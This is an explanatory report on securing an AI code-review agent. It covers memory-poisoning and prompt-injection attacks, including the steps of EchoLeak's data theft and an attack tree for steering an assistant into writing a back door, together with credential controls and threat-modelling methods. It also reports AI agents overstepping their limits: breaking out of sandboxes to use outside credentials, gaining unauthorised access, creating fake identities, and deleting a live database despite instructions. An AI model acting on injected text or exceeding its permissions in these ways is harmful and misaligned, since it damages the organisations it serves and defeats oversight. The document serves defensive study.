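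Across three kinds of agent built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record in the agent's memory succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions produced the false reasoning. These models are old, and the medical and question-answering agents stored every exchange without checking it. When the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but the rate stayed above 80% on another set and in a shopping agent.

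Shared storage can also reveal one user's records to another without an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a search of a common store returned another user's entries. Splitting the store, searching only the current user's entries, or checking the owner of each result prevented this.

For the code-review assistant, the boundary between projects matters as much as the boundary between users, because the same programmers may work on public and private code. If the assistant keeps one memory for both, it could quote a private design decision in a public review, or apply a false convention it picked up from an outsider on the public project to private code.

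### Defences and what they cost

Das and colleagues measured security and usefulness, and defined usefulness as the average success rate across seven kinds of task for a mail assistant. These are their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable archive.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recall of the assistant's earlier advice |
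| Store nothing after reading outside mail | 5% | 71% | Anything learned in the rest of that session |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | The ends of longer entries |
| Label outside text and block sending once it is in the session | 0% | 71% | Reading mail and then replying in one session |

Short attacks can still fit within the limit on entry length, and on the explicit list the limit gave no protection with Gemini. The labelling rule provably prevents stored outside text from triggering sending in a later session, provided the labels are complete. But the rule would make the code-review assistant useless for outside contributions, because every such review involves reading a stranger's text and then posting a comment.

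**Signed records.** Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, try to keep more of memory's usefulness. Their system attaches a digital signature to each entry to prove who wrote it. This stops a stranger from inserting a record directly, but not the contributor's attack, where the assistant itself writes the note and the signature is genuine. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier texts each entry came from, and rates entries from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new entry gets

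rating = the highest rating among its sources whose influence exceeds a threshold *τ*

A simple version treats every source as having full influence, and another uses a second model to estimate each source's influence. If the contributor's comment has a rating of 3 and strongly influences the note, the note also gets a 3. The assistant can still use the note to answer a question, but the system blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

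In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and the full MemLineage system stopped all three. In a test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 undefended trials and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

The system fails if it doesn't record a source or underestimates the source's influence. Suppose the estimated influence is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth summary, it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so the entry loses its warning label if the threshold *τ* is 0.3 but keeps it if *τ* is 0.1. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source, but this also blocks reminders that users saved themselves. Like CaMeL, the system protects the agent's actions but not its assessment of the code.

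**Separate stores.** Xu and colleagues put system rules and user preferences in different stores and told the agent that the rules take priority. The results depended heavily on the model and framework. The success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 97.2% to 2.8% in one framework, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded every time in the other. Separate stores for each user or project protect more reliably because the wrapper can enforce them. They don't stop an attacker who has hijacked the victim's account, a malicious tool like Gao's, or a false note planted in the project it targets. Separating projects also prevents the assistant from applying a lesson from one to another.

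**Expiry.** If the company deleted notes after 60 sessions, the note in the earlier example would take effect about 3 times instead of 15, but it would still have a 95% chance of taking effect at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a record just before the victim arrives. Expiry also deletes true notes, such as a rule that a version number must match in three files, which the assistant then has to relearn.

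A person could approve every new note before it is saved, but would have to recognise when a plausible convention is false. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the reviewer. With a prompt written for the attack on medical records, it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on one medical dataset, but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. With a more general prompt, it caught 53 of 135 malicious questions aimed at the shopping agent, and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the same medical dataset.

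Defences applied when memory is written also do little about records already stored. When Xu and colleagues had the agent summarise conversations before storing them, only 61% to 64% of the malicious preferences survived, but those that did worked every time. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) similarly found that with a defensive prompt, far fewer malicious instructions reached memory, but the prompt gave limited protection against those already stored. A company that adds a filter therefore needs to check its existing memory too.

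### Attacks on real products

Researchers have demonstrated memory attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini that could steal users' data. Das and colleagues describe most of these as proofs of concept that companies soon patched. Cisco showed that a malicious software package could change Claude Code's memory files and stay active across projects and restarts. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability, according to Gadgil and colleagues. They also cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that used malicious skills to poison OpenClaw's memory files, which is the strongest sign that attackers as well as researchers are using the method.

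These cases confirm that the attacks can work on deployed products, but they don't show how often they succeed. The laboratory studies report success rates, but mostly for agents the researchers built themselves, which may lack a commercial product's other defences.

Tests on coding agents differ on how easily an attacker can get text into memory. Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found it hard to use outside text to make either agent overwrite its own memory files. Text already in the files could influence both current and later sessions, although success varied a lot between models and attack goals. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports much more success at inserting text, with an average of 66.9% of attempts succeeding on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. Gadgil and colleagues made only exploratory attempts at this step, so the difference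 may come partly from how hard each team tried. Attackers can also avoid this step by sharing malicious memory files online, since programmers often copy such files from strangers.

A planted memory file doesn't always do what the attacker wants. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) gave Claude Code and another coding agent, OpenCode, files with instructions to leave out security checks when writing code. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Steering an agent towards a particular tool may be easier than making it write less secure code. The study covered writing code rather than reviewing it, so it doesn't show whether a false note could make the assistant miss a back door.

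It also found that users can't rely on the agent to warn them. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, but OpenCode almost never did. Even agents that identified the file as an attack sometimes then wrote vulnerable code.

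## How credentials change the risk

At stage three, a false note could lead the code-review assistant to let somebody else's back door through. At stage four, the company gives the assistant a token that can write to repositories, and a similar note could lead it to write one itself.

Without an access token, a model can output a request to change a file, but the server that stores the repository will refuse it. When the model has a token, the server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, and covers this repository and this kind of action. If so, the server makes the change. It never receives the prompt, so it can't distinguish a change that a programmer wanted from one caused by a prompt injection or by the model's own mistake.

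### Hardy's confused deputy

Programs misused their authority in this way long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler also kept a file called STAT that recorded which language features people used. To let the compiler update STAT, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records in a file called BILL.

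1. Anyone who ran the compiler could ask for debugging output and name a file to receive it.
2. One user had learned the name of the billing file, and typed that.
3. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to write there.
4. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the licence to write the statistics and should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied. Hardy doesn't blame the code that wrote the output, because that code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

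The parts of the story match the assistant quite closely:

| Tymshare | The assistant at stage four |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
| The user who typed the name of the billing file | An outside contributor whose comment reaches the prompt |
| The licence for the home directory | The token that can write to repositories |
| STAT | The file that a programmer asked the assistant to fix |
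| BILL | Any other file the token covers, such as the login code |
| The operating system | The server that stores the repositories |

At stage four, the company changes only the permissions, as at Tymshare. The model is no easier to fool than before, but fooling it now does more damage. However, the assistant is harder to protect than the compiler. The compiler's hostile input was a file name, which arrived in a known place, while the assistant may act on an instruction anywhere in the text it reads. This is why David C called language models "inherently confusable".

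Tymshare first let programs choose which authority to use for each request. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file kept growing. Adding a permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and adding a restriction broke programs people relied on.

Hardy came to prefer what security engineers call capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL would gain nothing by knowing its name. Hardy worked for a company that had built an operating system on this principle, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

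For each task, the assistant's wrapper could fetch a new token that covers only the project under review. A hostile comment could still name a file in another repository, but the server would refuse the write. This would have helped with the GitHub tools that Willison warned about. Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* describes a May 2025 attack on those tools in which an agent leaked private data although nobody had stolen its credentials.

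### Least privilege and the reach of a token

Tymshare gave the compiler access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. This violated least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires, and only for as long as the job requires it.

A rough way to compare tokens is to multiply the number of repositories a token covers by the number of minutes it stays valid. Ninety days is 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes.

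| Token | Reach in repository-minutes |
|---|---|
| One repository for 15 minutes | 15 |
| 400 repositories for 15 minutes | 6,000 |
| One repository for 90 days | 129,600 |
| 400 repositories for 90 days | 51,840,000 |

The last token has about 3.5 million times the reach of the first, mostly because it lasts longer. Shortening its lifetime from 90 days to 15 minutes would reduce its reach 8,640-fold, and limiting it to one repository instead of 400 would reduce it 400-fold.

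This figure is most useful for judging what happens if a token leaks. Someone who finds a 15-minute token in last week's log files can't use it. But the calculation counts a minute of access to a test project the same as a minute of access to the payment system, and it doesn't distinguish read access from write access. It also understates the danger from an agent that a stranger has misdirected, because that agent has a valid token when it acts and can change a file in seconds.

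Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Tymshare could have listed in advance every file the compiler needed. An assistant investigating a failing test may find the cause in a repository that nobody expected it to open. If its token doesn't cover that repository, the task fails, and the easiest response is to issue a broader token. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

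### Whose identity the agent uses

The server also uses a token to identify whose request it is handling. An agent can use the login of the person who started it or have its own account. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, KloudStax chief technology officer Vinay Thakker rules out simply using the person's login, because the agent would be able to reach everything the person can, and nobody could tell their actions apart afterwards.

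Thakker would give every agent its own identity, then ask whether it works for the business or for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it acts only as itself. It can read the queue but can change only labels and where tickets go. An agent that does a task for an engineer sends the engineer's identity along with its own, and can do only what both are allowed to do. If the engineer can write to 12 repositories and the agent to 400, the agent can write to at most 12 when working for that engineer.

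The code-review assistant would need both arrangements, because it works for the business when it automatically reviews each incoming change and for a programmer when that programmer asks it to fix something.

Some platforms give each agent its own account, but agents often run on the access of the employee who set them up. The logs then show only the employee, and if that employee moves to another job in the company, the agent may keep its old access. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) summarises data that Nudge Security, which sells software for finding out which AI tools a company's staff use, published from its customers' systems. Among customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten.

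Nudge sells a product that addresses this problem, so it benefits from alarm about it, and its customers may not be typical. But it counted what was actually running, which is better evidence than asking managers what they think is running.

The permissions that employees grant to AI tools also last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that companies had granted to an AI chat tool called Drift, and used them to take data from hundreds of those companies without needing their passwords.

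### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The exchange's incident report, as told by Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes five months of preparation:

- **June:** An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who he worked with.
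- **September:** Someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then they moved on to others.

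The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can spend its money. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers had instead got into a service that could submit withdrawals. The keys apparently stayed secret, but the attackers still took the money because the signing service accepted requests that carried valid credentials.

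It is hard to judge how much the AI tool contributed. Ori Segal, whose company Cybore makes a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. He attributes the rest to familiar methods, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "None of it required a model". On his account, the theft is better evidence for least privilege in general than for a danger specific to agents. The theft still shows that attackers who get inside a company may look for its AI tools and use whatever access those tools have.

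A token that expired after 15 minutes wouldn't have protected the first five wallets, which the attackers emptied in four minutes. It might have helped earlier in the attack, if they were relying on credentials stolen days before.

### Misuse with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its permissions without anyone tricking it. Anthropic tests for this by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checking whether they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

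If the assistant encountered 100 such openings in a year, these rates would mean about 39 breaches with the older model and three with the newer one. The tests don't measure how often real deployments contain such openings. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore be limited to tests.

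Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by a single partner. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, although it relied on a Claude model to review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged.

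These models had instructions to attack something and a false description of their environment, so the incidents provide little evidence about how a model behaves when a programmer asks for a bug fix. They do show that a model can act on a mistaken belief about what it is allowed to touch. An assistant with a valid token could do the same if it mistook a live repository for a test copy.

The incident AISI discovered in July is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about internet access, because AISI had deliberately given the model that access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since judged Mythos 5's conduct in that test to be severe. The model had submitted its harmful code under fake identities it had created. Least privilege limits the credentials a company gives an agent, but an agent that can open new accounts, or pick up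 a password left in a file, has access the company never granted.

### Short-lived tokens and credential proxies

The simplest control is to make tokens expire quickly, but this fails if the agent also holds a refresh token, which can obtain new ones. Thakker calls a refresh token a long-lived secret by another name. He also suggests tying each token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol similarly ties tokens to the service they are meant for. According to Identra, since June 2025 it has required software to name that service when requesting a token and has barred servers from passing a client's token to another service.

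A credential proxy goes further by keeping the secret away from the agent. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a token. The proxy checks which agent is asking, obtains a short-lived token for that one request, attaches it and sends the request on. A prompt injection can't make the model reveal a token that never entered its prompt. The malicious tools that Hu and colleagues describe, which search the agent's files for passwords and keys, would find none there. For services that accept only permanent keys, Thakker sees a proxy as the only way to keep the key out of the agent.

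An agent can use a token it can't see. Thakker warns that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. Binance's signing service had much the same weakness, since it kept the keys hidden but signed thieves' withdrawals. A proxy therefore needs rules about which requests to accept from which agent. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the company can't tell from the logs which of them acted. Moving a secret to the proxy also doesn't protect it if it's still on the same machine as the agent.

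### Approval and delegated identity

Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The assistant could write its fix to a separate branch, and the fix would reach the main code only after the same review as a programmer's work. A person could then catch a change that every automatic check had allowed. This depends on the person reading carefully, which the paid testers of Claude Code mostly didn't. If the company lets the assistant's own approval count, the assistant could approve its own changes.

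Under delegation, the assistant sends the programmer's identity with each request, but this doesn't show who chose the action. Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to fix a contributor's change, and a comment in that change leads the assistant to edit something else. The server receives the request under the programmer's name, so the edit appears in the log as the work of someone who knew nothing about it.

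NIST's draft addresses part of this problem. Booth and colleagues propose a project that would link each agent to the person it acts for and record the agent's actions under its own identity. It would also track where prompts and data came from, so that a system could treat an action differently if a stranger's text had influenced it. They want to build on existing standards where possible, including OAuth, which lets someone grant an application limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity.

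The work is at an early stage, and the draft consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action or convey its intent. It covers agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk by a co-author of the draft, reports more than 600 formal responses.

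One proposal for coding agents, from a company called Project Navi, would use separate containers for the untrusted agent, a broker and the privileged program that carries out actions. It would also ask a person for informed consent and use "capability leases", which seem to be Hardy's capabilities with an expiry date.

### Harmful acts within the permitted scope

Suppose the company adopts all of these controls. A programmer asks the assistant to get a contributor's change working. The proxy obtains a 15-minute token for that branch only, and the request carries both identities. The project contains the program from the earlier example, which rejects any name longer than 16 bytes. In a comment in the change, the contributor claims that this limit is out of date and that another part of the program now checks the length. The assistant relies on this claim and deletes the check.

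Suppose an assistant uses a valid token to delete a length check from a file on the correct branch, and both the assistant and the programmer are allowed to edit that file. Least privilege can't prevent the deletion, because adding a length check and removing one require the same permission. The proxy allows the harmful edit because it is authorised, and the log records it accurately. Only code review before the merge could stop it, and the reviewer would have to notice one missing line and doubt a plausible explanation for it.

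The company could bar the assistant from editing any file that handles outside input. That would have prevented this deletion, but it would also stop the assistant from adding missing checks in the files where they matter most.

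## Whether established security methods are enough for agents

When the assistant deleted the length check, every access control worked, but the harmful change still reached code review. Security engineers have methods for finding gaps like this before an attacker does. They developed most of these methods for ordinary software and disagree about how well the methods suit agents.

One side treats an agent as privileged software with familiar risks. Hale (2026) writes in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* that security teams only need to reframe what they already know, and that agents need their own identities, controls and accountability. Many attacks on agents have older counterparts, such as Hardy's confused deputy. On this view, companies are harmed because they don't apply the methods they have. Segal attributes the Binance theft to reused credentials and an overly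 broad permission, which fits this view well.

Others say the older methods assume predictable parts. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that trust boundaries stay fairly fixed in ordinary software. In an agent, the model decides as it runs which boundaries to cross, and the text it reads can influence that decision. Chu adds that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack that goes through another part.

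Both sides want isolation, narrow permissions and good logs. They disagree about whether a conventional review will find an attack that uses several parts of the system, each of which works as designed.

### STRIDE

STRIDE, which comes from Microsoft, is one of the most widely used methods. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, explain the procedure. An analyst draws a data flow diagram with four kinds of element: outside parties, processes, data stores, and the flows of data between them. The analyst then goes through the elements and considers which of six types of threat apply to each. For the code-review assistant, these might be:

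- **Spoofing:** a contributor submits a change under a programmer's name.
- **Tampering:** someone alters the assistant's stored notes.
- **Repudiation:** a programmer denies making an edit, and the logs can't show whether the programmer or the assistant made it.
- **Information disclosure:** private code appears in a public review.
- **Denial of service:** someone opens thousands of pull requests and uses up the assistant's budget.
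- **Elevation of privilege:** a contributor's code escapes from the test machine and gains access to the company's servers.

This works well for the ordinary parts of the system, such as the server that stores the repositories. The agent is harder to place on the diagram. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

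Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly either. The contributor posts under their own name, through a channel the company opened for comments, and the assistant uses only permissions it already has. An analyst could classify this as tampering or elevation of privilege, but probably only after identifying the attack by some other means.

### A system whose every part passed review

Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 Troopers security conference, illustrates the problem with EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot:

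1. The attacker sends an email that contains invisible instructions. Nobody has to open it.
2. Days later, the user asks Copilot to summarise recent emails, and Copilot retrieves the hostile one along with the rest.
3. The instructions get Copilot to include an image in its answer. The image's web address contains the most sensitive text from the emails.
4. The user's browser tries to load the image, which sends that text to the attacker.

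Schneider then goes through four components as a conventional reviewer might. The email intake has proper access controls, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tools check permissions against an approved list. All four components pass, with no bugs of the usual kind.

The talk is persuasive about the danger of reviewing parts in isolation, but it is weaker evidence against STRIDE. The four passes are Schneider's reconstruction rather than a record of Microsoft's own review. They also leave out the browser, which loaded an image from an address the model had written. An analyst who drew that data flow would have had good reason to consider information disclosure.

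In the talk *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) accepts much of this. Schneider says such an attack looks compliant when an analyst applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the analyst applies it to the whole path. Schneider also recommends keeping STRIDE for individual components.

### Attack trees

Security engineers used attack trees to examine whole paths long before language models existed. The attacker's goal goes at the top of the tree, and the branches show what has to happen for the attacker to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, so blocking one leaves the others open. Where the attacker needs every branch, blocking any one stops the attack.

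Schneider says choosing the goal is the hard part, because a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to a vague tree. He suggests writing a sentence that names the attacker, what they want and why. For the assistant, this could be "As an outside contributor, I want the assistant to write my back door, so that I can get into every system that runs this software."

He also recommends treating the agent as a possible attacker. It might misbehave by itself, or a stranger might turn it against its own user. Teams forget the second risk more often.

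### What the newer schemes add

OWASP already had a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection in first place. In December 2025, it published a separate list for agents, developed with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The last column of this table gives a rough match with STRIDE.

| OWASP's risk for agents | What happens | Closest STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|
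| Goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do | None |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | None |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or inherited access | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, package or model is hostile | Tampering |
| Unexpected code execution | Text ends up running as a command | Elevation of privilege |
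| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects later work | Tampering |
| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges or alters a message | Spoofing, tampering |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads to other agents or sessions | Denial of service, in part |
| Exploitation of human trust | A person acts on misleading output | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully outside its purpose | None |

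More than half of these entries would be familiar to someone who uses STRIDE, and tool misuse is close to Hardy's confused deputy. A new name can still help if it leads an analyst to check for a threat they might otherwise miss. Memory poisoning is a kind of tampering, for instance, but listing it separately reminds analysts that the harm may come weeks later. The clearest additions are goal hijack and rogue agents, since a rogue agent can do harm without any attacker.

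The list also comes with a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Least privilege would restrict which repositories the assistant can write to. Under least agency, the company would also consider whether the assistant needs to write anything without a person's prior approval.

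MAESTRO divides an agent into layers and lists threats for each. The original version, by Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, has seven:

1. the foundation model
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the wider ecosystem of agents and users

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers. Many of its threats are old ones, such as denial of service. It is mainly useful as a checklist of places that teams might forget, such as the monitoring system, where an attacker could feed in false data to hide an incident.

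Schneider's five zones are inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. An analyst picks a place where hostile text could enter and traces what it could do in each zone. Analysts use the zones to find a path, the attack tree to record it, and OWASP's list to get names and suggested defences for each step. Schneider says the zones aren't a new list of threats.

Other proposals change STRIDE itself. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six threat types but broadens them, so that tampering includes contaminated training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaks. This is mostly renaming, and it could mislead, because the usual defences against gaining administrator access do little against a jailbreak. *ASTRIDE* (2025) instead adds a seventh type for attacks specific to agents.

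*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE and OWASP's lists can't follow a threat through memory, planning and tools. That is a fair criticism of lists, but an ordinary attack tree can follow a threat through all three.

### A threat model for the stage-four assistant

At stage four, the assistant has tools, memory and a write token. The company, which has both public and private projects, wants to protect:

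- the main code, because a back door there would reach everyone who runs the software
- private code and design decisions
- passwords and tokens, including the assistant's own
- the assistant's notes, because later reviews depend on them
- the programmers' ability to keep working

These are the parties involved:

- **Programmers** are trusted, but they make mistakes and can lose control of their accounts.
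- **Outside contributors** are untrusted, and the assistant reads their text and runs their code.
- **Tool suppliers** can change a tool after the company has approved it.
- **The model's developer and the repository host** could do serious damage, and the company mostly has to trust them.
- **The model** counts as potentially malicious, as Rescorla advises.

Data or commands cross a trust boundary when:

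- an outsider's text enters the prompt
- test output enters the prompt
- the model's request reaches the wrapper
- a session saves a note, or a later session retrieves it
- the token reaches the repository server
- a proposed change enters the main code

This attack tree covers the contributor who wants the assistant to write a back door.

```
GOAL: the assistant's back door enters the main code
(the attacker needs all of 1 to 4)

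1. Hostile text reaches the model (any one)
   a. in a comment in a pull request
   b. in output from the contributor's code during tests
   c. in a reply from an outside tool

2. The text steers a session with a write token (any one)
   a. at once, in the session that read it
   b. later, through memory (all three)
      - the assistant saves the text as a note
      - a later session retrieves the note
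      - the model follows it

3. The token covers the file the attacker wants to change

4. The change passes review (any one)
   a. the assistant's own approval is enough
   b. a person approves it without noticing
```

An attack through 1a, 2b, 3 and 4b uses a tool, the memory and the credential. The company can put controls on every branch, but each control leaves some risk.

| Branch | Controls | What can still go wrong |
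|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile text arrives | Run tests on an isolated machine with no secrets; allow only reviewed versions of tools | Comments still arrive, because reading them is part of the job |
| 2a. It works at once | Give no write token to a session that reads outside text | A programmer may want the assistant to fix the outsider's own change |
| 2b. It works later | Record each note's source; block writes that depend on outside text; separate the projects' notes | A note can lose its warning label when the assistant rewrites it |
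| 3. The token covers the file | Use a proxy and a 15-minute token for one branch of the code | The assistant makes a harmful edit within that branch |
| 4. The change passes review | Require a person's approval for everything the assistant writes | The person misses the back door |

Schneider recommends putting estimates on an attack tree to see how much each control matters. Suppose one hostile comment has a 2% chance of steering the model immediately. Suppose also the assistant saves the comment as a note 20% of the time, a relevant session retrieves the note half the time, and the model then follows it 30% of the time. The chance of success through memory is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%, and the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. If the token covers the file and reviewers miss one back door in ten, the whole attack succeeds about 0.49% of the time.

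With the same invented figures, refusing to save notes from outside text would reduce this to 0.2%. Letting the assistant's own approval count would raise it to 4.9%, so the review rule matters more than the memory rule here. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which may be too optimistic because an explanation plausible enough to fool the model might also fool the reviewer.

Schneider also wants at least two independent controls on every important step. The review step has only one, the human reviewer, so the company could add tests that the assistant can't edit. A test that sends a 17-byte name would catch the deleted length check, however convincing the contributor's comment was. But tests only catch flaws somebody thought to test for, so the main remaining risk is a new kind of flaw, in a file the assistant may edit, with a believable reason for the change. A company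 might accept that risk for its documentation but keep the assistant out of its login code.

Other goals need their own trees. An attacker who wants to steal private code needs a tool that can send it out, but doesn't need a write token. The company should also plan for accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2025 case with no attacker, in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. For the code-review assistant, the main precautions would be backups that the assistant can't reach and a token that can't delete branches.

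### Who can supply each entry

Neither the company that deploys the assistant nor the model's developer can write all of this alone. Often a third company makes the product, as GitHub does with Copilot's reviewer.

| Entry | Who can supply it | When to redo it |
|---|---|---|
| Which code matters most | Deployer | A new project, or a private project becomes public |
| Who can get text into the prompt | Deployer | A new tool or a new source of contributions |
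| How often hostile text steers the model | Developer, then tests in the real wrapper | A new model version or new instructions in the prompt |
| How the model behaves when nobody attacks it | Developer, then the deployer's logs | A new model version |
| How the assistant saves and retrieves notes | Product maker | A new memory design, or more people share the notes |
| What the token covers | Deployer | A wider or longer-lasting token |
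| Whose approval counts | Deployer | Any change to the review rules |

A new tool requires the most work because the company has to check it against every tool already connected, since the danger often comes from a combination. A new model version may leave the diagram unchanged but make the estimates on the tree out of date. Even if the new version resists hostile text better, the company has to check that it hasn't become more willing to act without asking. A token with wider access changes the worst possible outcome, even if an attack is no more likely.

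Leath and Huang found that threat models went out of date when developers added a tool, changed the system prompt or connected a new kind of memory. Their open-source scanner, TITO, compares the threats before and after each proposed code change, and can block a change that adds a serious one. But it mainly examines the code, so it could easily miss an administrator widening a token's permissions on a settings page, or an update to a model that the company reaches over the internet.

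Certification doesn't remove the need for threat modelling. AIUC-1 is a security standard for agents that outside auditors check. OWASP compared its own list with the standard in May 2026 and found eight areas where the standard lacked or only partly covered controls that OWASP recommends. Schneider reports that a July update filled some of these gaps, but that the standard still doesn't require a kill switch for a compromised agent. He therefore treats the attack tree as the main record. A company that worked only from the standard might remove a control because no auditor checks it, even though the tree shows why it is needed.

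### Tests of the methods

Few studies have tested whether any of these methods finds real attacks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues came fairly close when they applied three methods for generative AI to one company's system. The system reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports, so hostile text is an obvious danger. They then compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language models and found that nine applied to the system.

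The method based on STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection. The other two covered four each, including prompt injection. None covered supply chain problems or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power or freedom than it needs. Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and they preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software.

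This study supports the claim that STRIDE needs to be supplemented for language models, but it also shows that newer methods can have large gaps. The study was small, covered a single system, and measured agreement with a list rather than success in predicting attacks.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared STRIDE with MAESTRO on a Google protocol that lets agents make payments. The researchers used MAESTRO to compile a list of 48 threats. They then gave descriptions of the protocol to STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model for STRIDE analysis. The tool fully identified 19 of the 48 threats, partly identified 13 and missed 16, and it found nothing the researchers had missed. Two outside annotators agreed that all 16 missed threats were valid and distinct. The tool did worst on accountability, where it missed four of seven threats, such as gaps in the records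 needed to settle a dispute.

The result favours MAESTRO, but the comparison was uneven. It compared the work of researchers who had studied the protocol closely with the output of an automated tool that ran once for each of five system designs. A skilled person using STRIDE might have found more. The study still gives good evidence that some of the threats are real, because the researchers built working attacks for all eight they rated as high risk.

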